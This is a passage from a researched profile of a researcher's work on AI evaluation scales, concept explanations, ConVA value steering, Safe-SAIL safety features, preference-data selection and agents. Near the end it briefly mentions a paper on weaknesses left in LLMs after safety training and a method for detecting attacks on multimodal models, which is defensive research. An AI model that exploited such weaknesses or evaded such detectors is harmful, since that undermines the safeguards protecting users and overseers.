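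The strongest evidence for measuring constructs comes from a project that did not involve Wang. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 scales for the demands a task makes, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. An LLM used the scales' written criteria to rate 16,108 test items on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. The researchers then ran 15 LLMs on the items and plotted how each model's success rate fell as demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

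In their simplified example with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. To make the actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. It was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, according to Microsoft Research's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. It was also more accurate than predictors that did not use the scales, especially on new kinds of task, where Wang and colleagues had expected constructs to be most useful.

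The method supports their general argument but departs from some of the techniques they recommended. Zhou and colleagues objected that the results of factor analysis and item response theory depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are included. Their own ratings come from written criteria, so a model's profile does not depend on how other models perform, which avoids much of the population problem. The *ADELE technical blog*, from the same team, adds that it makes little sense to explain LLMs by one to three underlying abilities when they succeed at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones. That criticism applies to the three-factor analysis in the 2023 preprint. The new method predicts performance on new tasks, but it still needs thousands of test results for each model.

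Sun, Stillwell, Hernández-Orallo and Xie, four of Wang's six co-authors on the psychometrics paper, also co-wrote *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which was published in *Nature*. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing researchers and professionals, published the psychometrics paper in May 2026.

By then other researchers were working on similar ideas. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, argued for adaptive tests that select items to suit each model. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the 18 scales to pick smaller sets of test items, which makes evaluation cheaper.

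Most of this work measures what a model can do, while FULCRA was about the values its answers favour. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the general scales hopes to extend them to propensities, a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways. The 2023 preprint had already listed two of Schwartz's values, security and conformity, among the constructs that developers might want to build into a system and test for.

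## Research at Renmin on model internals and preference training

At Renmin, Wang applied the psychometrics paper's advice about checking tests to her own field, where researchers had many ways to score explanations of models but little idea which scores to trust.

### Testing explanations of concepts

The noise measure from 2019 showed which words a layer kept, but not what the layer had computed from them. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), with Wang as last author, studies methods for finding whole concepts, such as "computer networks", inside a model. It defines a concept as a virtual neuron, a function that maps a layer's activation to a number that is positive when the concept is present. This definition covers single neurons, directions among activations and features found by a second network, so the same tests work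 on all of them.

One test is for faithfulness, which Wang had called fidelity in her 2022 keynote. It removes the concept from the activation h and measures how much the output changes. If the concept corresponds to a direction v, the new activation is:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Suppose h = (4, 2) and v = (1, 1). Then v·h = 6 and v·v = 2, so the test subtracts (6/2)v = (3, 3) from h and leaves (1, −1), which has no component along v. If the output barely changes after this subtraction, the model was not relying on the concept.

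The other test measures readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. In a common method, an LLM reads a few texts that strongly activate the concept and writes an explanation. An LLM then uses the explanation to predict how strongly other texts will activate the concept, and more accurate predictions earn a higher score. Li and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation and can draw on more than 2,000 texts per concept instead of fewer than 100. They collect the words that activate the concept most and calculate how closely related they are. A concept whose top words were "Internet", "computer" and "networks" would score well. The idea comes from research on topic models, which is close to Wang's doctoral work.

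They then checked whether the measures were reliable and valid. To test reliability, they scored the same concepts twice, looking for a correlation of at least 0.9, and compared results across subsets of the data. Four measures proved unreliable: the LLM's guessing score, one measure of faithfulness, and two of their own readability measures, based on how often the activating words occurred together. As evidence of validity, automatic scores for related words agreed closely with human ratings. Such scores can still miss a concept like sarcasm, which people understand easily but which has no typical vocabulary.

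### ConVA

Removing a direction can show whether a model uses a concept, and adding one might control the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such control with Schwartz's ten basic values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Wang was third of seven authors and one of two corresponding authors. Their method, ConVA, finds a direction for each value and shifts activations along it as the model generates text. They call each direction a value vector, which is different from the list of ten scores in FULCRA.

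To find the direction for a value such as security, researchers need texts that support the value and texts that oppose it. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for both, the supporting texts for security were often about digital or financial matters and the opposing ones were not, so a classifier could have separated them by topic. They then had GPT-4o write 100 supporting texts for each value, and an opposite for each text that kept the scene and sentence structure but changed what the character did. With this method, the two sets for security shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

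ConVA then trains a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability P that an activation h comes from a supporting text:

P = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The value vector v is w scaled to length 1.

While the model is answering, a gate decides whether to intervene. The gate is a separate small language model that estimates whether the prompt concerns the value. If it does, and P is below a chosen threshold P₀, ConVA adds εv to the activation, where ε is the smallest shift that brings P up to the threshold:

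ε = (logit(P₀) − w·h − b) / (w·v)

The logit is the reverse of the sigmoid. For security in Llama-2-7b-chat, P₀ was 0.975, which has a logit of 3.66. Suppose w has length 2, so that w·v = 2:

| w·h + b | P before the shift | Shift ε |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0 |

ConVA makes these shifts at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where the shifts tended to make the text less fluent.

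Jin and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to write 100 dilemmas for each value and to judge whether each answer put that value first. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA's success rate across the ten values was on average 29.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of competing methods. For every value, at least 97% of its answers were fluent. The gains reported for other models ranged from 13.8% to 98.5%. ConVA worked less well for the value "power" than for other values.

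Three people judged 100 answers from Llama-2-7b-chat and put ConVA's success rate at 79% to 87%, compared with 47% to 52% for an older steering method and 30% to 43% for a prompt telling the model to hold the value. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the three people on 94% of the answers, so its judgements seem sound.

The abstract describes these results as coming "without hurting LLM performance", which slightly overstates them. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 47.6% unaided and 45.5% with ConVA. Without the gate it scored 27.2%, barely better than chance. The gate therefore preserves most of the model's accuracy on questions unrelated to the value. But a question about whether two medicines are safe together may well open the gate for security, and the model still has to answer it correctly. The MMLU test did not cover such questions,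 because Jin and colleagues chose subjects they considered unrelated to all ten values.

### Values or wording

Steering changes more than tone. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones, the ordinary model offered pros and cons, while the model steered towards tradition called the old holidays a source of joy and connection that people should honour. Steering also worked when the prompt told the model to play a person who rejected the value. But the judge looked for answers that put the value first, which a balanced list of pros and cons doesn't do, so some of ConVA's gain may come from making the model take a side.

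It is less clear that the model's values changed. A value should affect behaviour on many kinds of task, but all of ConVA's tests were written dilemmas. A model that valued security would also take fewer risks when managing money or running code, even if nobody mentioned security. ConVA is unlikely to have this effect because its gate opens only when it detects the value in the prompt. ConVA is better described as controlling how a model answers questions about a value than as giving the model that value.

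The directions may also partly reflect vocabulary, because even in the matched texts for security, words such as "safe" and "secure" were frequent only on the supporting side. Some directions were unstable too. On one model, using only 80% of the training pairs cut the success rate for achievement and power by about 13% to 40%.

ConVA also handles only one value at a time, whereas a developer using BaseAlign can set a target for all ten. In early experiments, Jin and colleagues had trouble making answers follow a weighted mix of values. ConVA's advantage is that it can find a direction from 100 pairs of texts in less than about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning on FULCRA took up to 10 hours on a more powerful chip and gave much worse results, but the comparison did not include BaseAlign itself.

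### Safe-SAIL and the detection of attacks

Researchers using ConVA must choose a concept before looking for its direction. A sparse autoencoder lets them start without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, but someone still has to work out which. The standard approach, according to *SAGE* (2025), is to have an LLM explain each feature from the texts that activate it most, which gets expensive with thousands of features.

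Jiaqi Weng led Safe-SAIL, a 2026 project that applies this approach to safety, with Wang as last author. Safety concepts are rare in ordinary text, so many autoencoders capture them poorly. Before explaining any features, the group therefore scores autoencoders to find those most likely to represent safety in detail. It also tests explanations on segments of text, which cuts the cost of interpretation by 55%. The group published explanations of 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

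The saving is useful only if the explanations remain good. Safe-SAIL's test is the same kind of test as the LLM guessing score that Li and colleagues found unreliable two years earlier, so it would be worth running twice on the same features to see whether the scores agree.

A correct explanation of a feature also does not establish what the feature does. A feature that responds to violence may be active for a threat, a news report or a history lesson. Research by other groups suggests that such features can still be useful. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that these features worked better than a model's raw activations for classifying text in safety tasks. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers causal evidence. Amplifying safety features made responses to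 harmful prompts up to 32% less toxic, and suppressing them made responses more toxic. These results support the general approach, but they are not evidence for the particular explanations in Safe-SAIL's collection.

Wang has worked on both attacks on AI models and defences against them. In 2024, she and three co-authors published a paper on weaknesses that remain in LLMs after safety training. In 2026, she was last author of a paper on Learning to Detect, a method that detects attacks on models that handle both images and text by identifying unusual patterns in safety-related activations. It needs no examples of attacks for training, which helps it detect new kinds of attack. First author Shuang Liang and colleagues report that it detects unfamiliar attacks better than earlier methods on several models.

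Their main measure is the chance that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random innocent input. This does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise in a product. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack.

### Reward Consistency

Wang's work on training is mostly about which examples a model should learn from. Preference training often uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. When developers have two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a pair that teaches one can work against the other. Detailed instructions for picking a lock, for example, may be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to combining all goals into one score,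 because training then favours whichever goal is easiest to improve.

Zhihao Xu, Wang and three others proposed changing the data. Their 2026 paper introduces a principle called Reward Consistency. A pair satisfies it if separate reward models for each goal all score the preferred answer above the other one. In this invented example, each cell gives the preferred answer's score first:

| Pair | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Kept? |
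|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 against 0.5 | 0.9 against 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 against 0.4 | 0.3 against 0.8 | No |
| C | 0.2 against 0.7 | 0.9 against 0.4 | No |

Training on pair B would make the model more helpful at the expense of safety, and pair C would do the reverse. Xu and his co-authors proved that a pair eases the conflict between goals if and only if it is consistent. They then built a system to construct consistent pairs automatically, using a relaxed version of the rule for flexibility. When they trained models for both goals at once, helpfulness and harmlessness improved by an average of 23.07% over training on the original dataset. That figure is not a comparison with the best rival algorithm. The method can also be combined with existing algorithms.

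In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurate the reward models are. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a study of similar conflicts, avoids learned preference models because their scoring errors would add noise. It also cites evidence that longer answers account for most of the gain in reward when developers train models to be helpful. If a reward model overrates long answers, pairs can pass the consistency test and still train the language model to write needlessly long answers.

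I would also expect a cost to discarding pairs like B and C.

They show where the two goals conflict, and a model trained without them may be less prepared for prompts where no answer is best for both.

Two studies by other groups support the broader idea. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion about the data for training reward models themselves. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) kept the data and changed how training combines rewards. Its method penalises uneven scores, so 0.9 and 0.1 count for less than two scores of 0.5, even though the averages are equal. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, its largest model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a rival method. Neither study tested Reward Consistency, so they make the 23.07% gain more plausible but don't confirm it.

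### PAM and InfOES

Some conflicts between preferences depend on the prompt, and no choice of training pairs will remove them. Priority-Aware Metacognition (PAM), by Xu, Wang and two others, trains a reasoning model to decide which preference matters most before it answers. For example, if a user requests a dangerous recipe, the model should first recognise that harmlessness takes priority. It then monitors its reasoning using other knowledge about its own thinking, organised according to the psychologist John Flavell's theory of metacognition. PAM scored about 10 points higher on helpfulness and harmlessness benchmarks than models with the same training pipeline but without this step. If a model picks the wrong priority, it could still give a bad answer even when it reasons carefully.

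InfOES, the 2026 method that Wang developed with Xing Xie and other former Microsoft colleagues, selects training data during reinforcement learning. It estimates how each new example would affect the model's progress towards the alignment goal and drops those that would hinder it. Yifan Gong, the first author, and colleagues report better alignment in fewer training steps, and the method works with several reinforcement learning algorithms. A 2025 paper led by Meng Li, with Wang as fourth author, applied a similar idea within a single answer by giving more weight to meaningful words than to filler.

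### Agents, tools and other current work

Four of Wang's nine language-processing papers from 2026 are not mainly about alignment. Two of these are about agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions and using tools. SOAR, led by Meng Li, trains an agent to learn from its environment's responses, especially to actions the agent was confident about. It improved results by up to 7.0% on general reasoning and 16.9% on research tasks. GEM, led by Xu, addresses the shortage of tool-use examples by turning ordinary text about solving problems into practice conversations. A model trained on these conversations improved by 14.9% on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark.

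The other two are about retrieval and creative writing. PanoramaRAG gives a model an overview of a whole document collection before it searches for details, which helps with questions that no single passage can answer. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so the creative writing paper, led by Qian Cao, has the model plan in stages and rewards plans that differ from one another.

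Wang's recent work also extends beyond text. dblp lists a 2024 paper on image captions and a 2025 preprint on generating one person's physical reaction to another person's movements.
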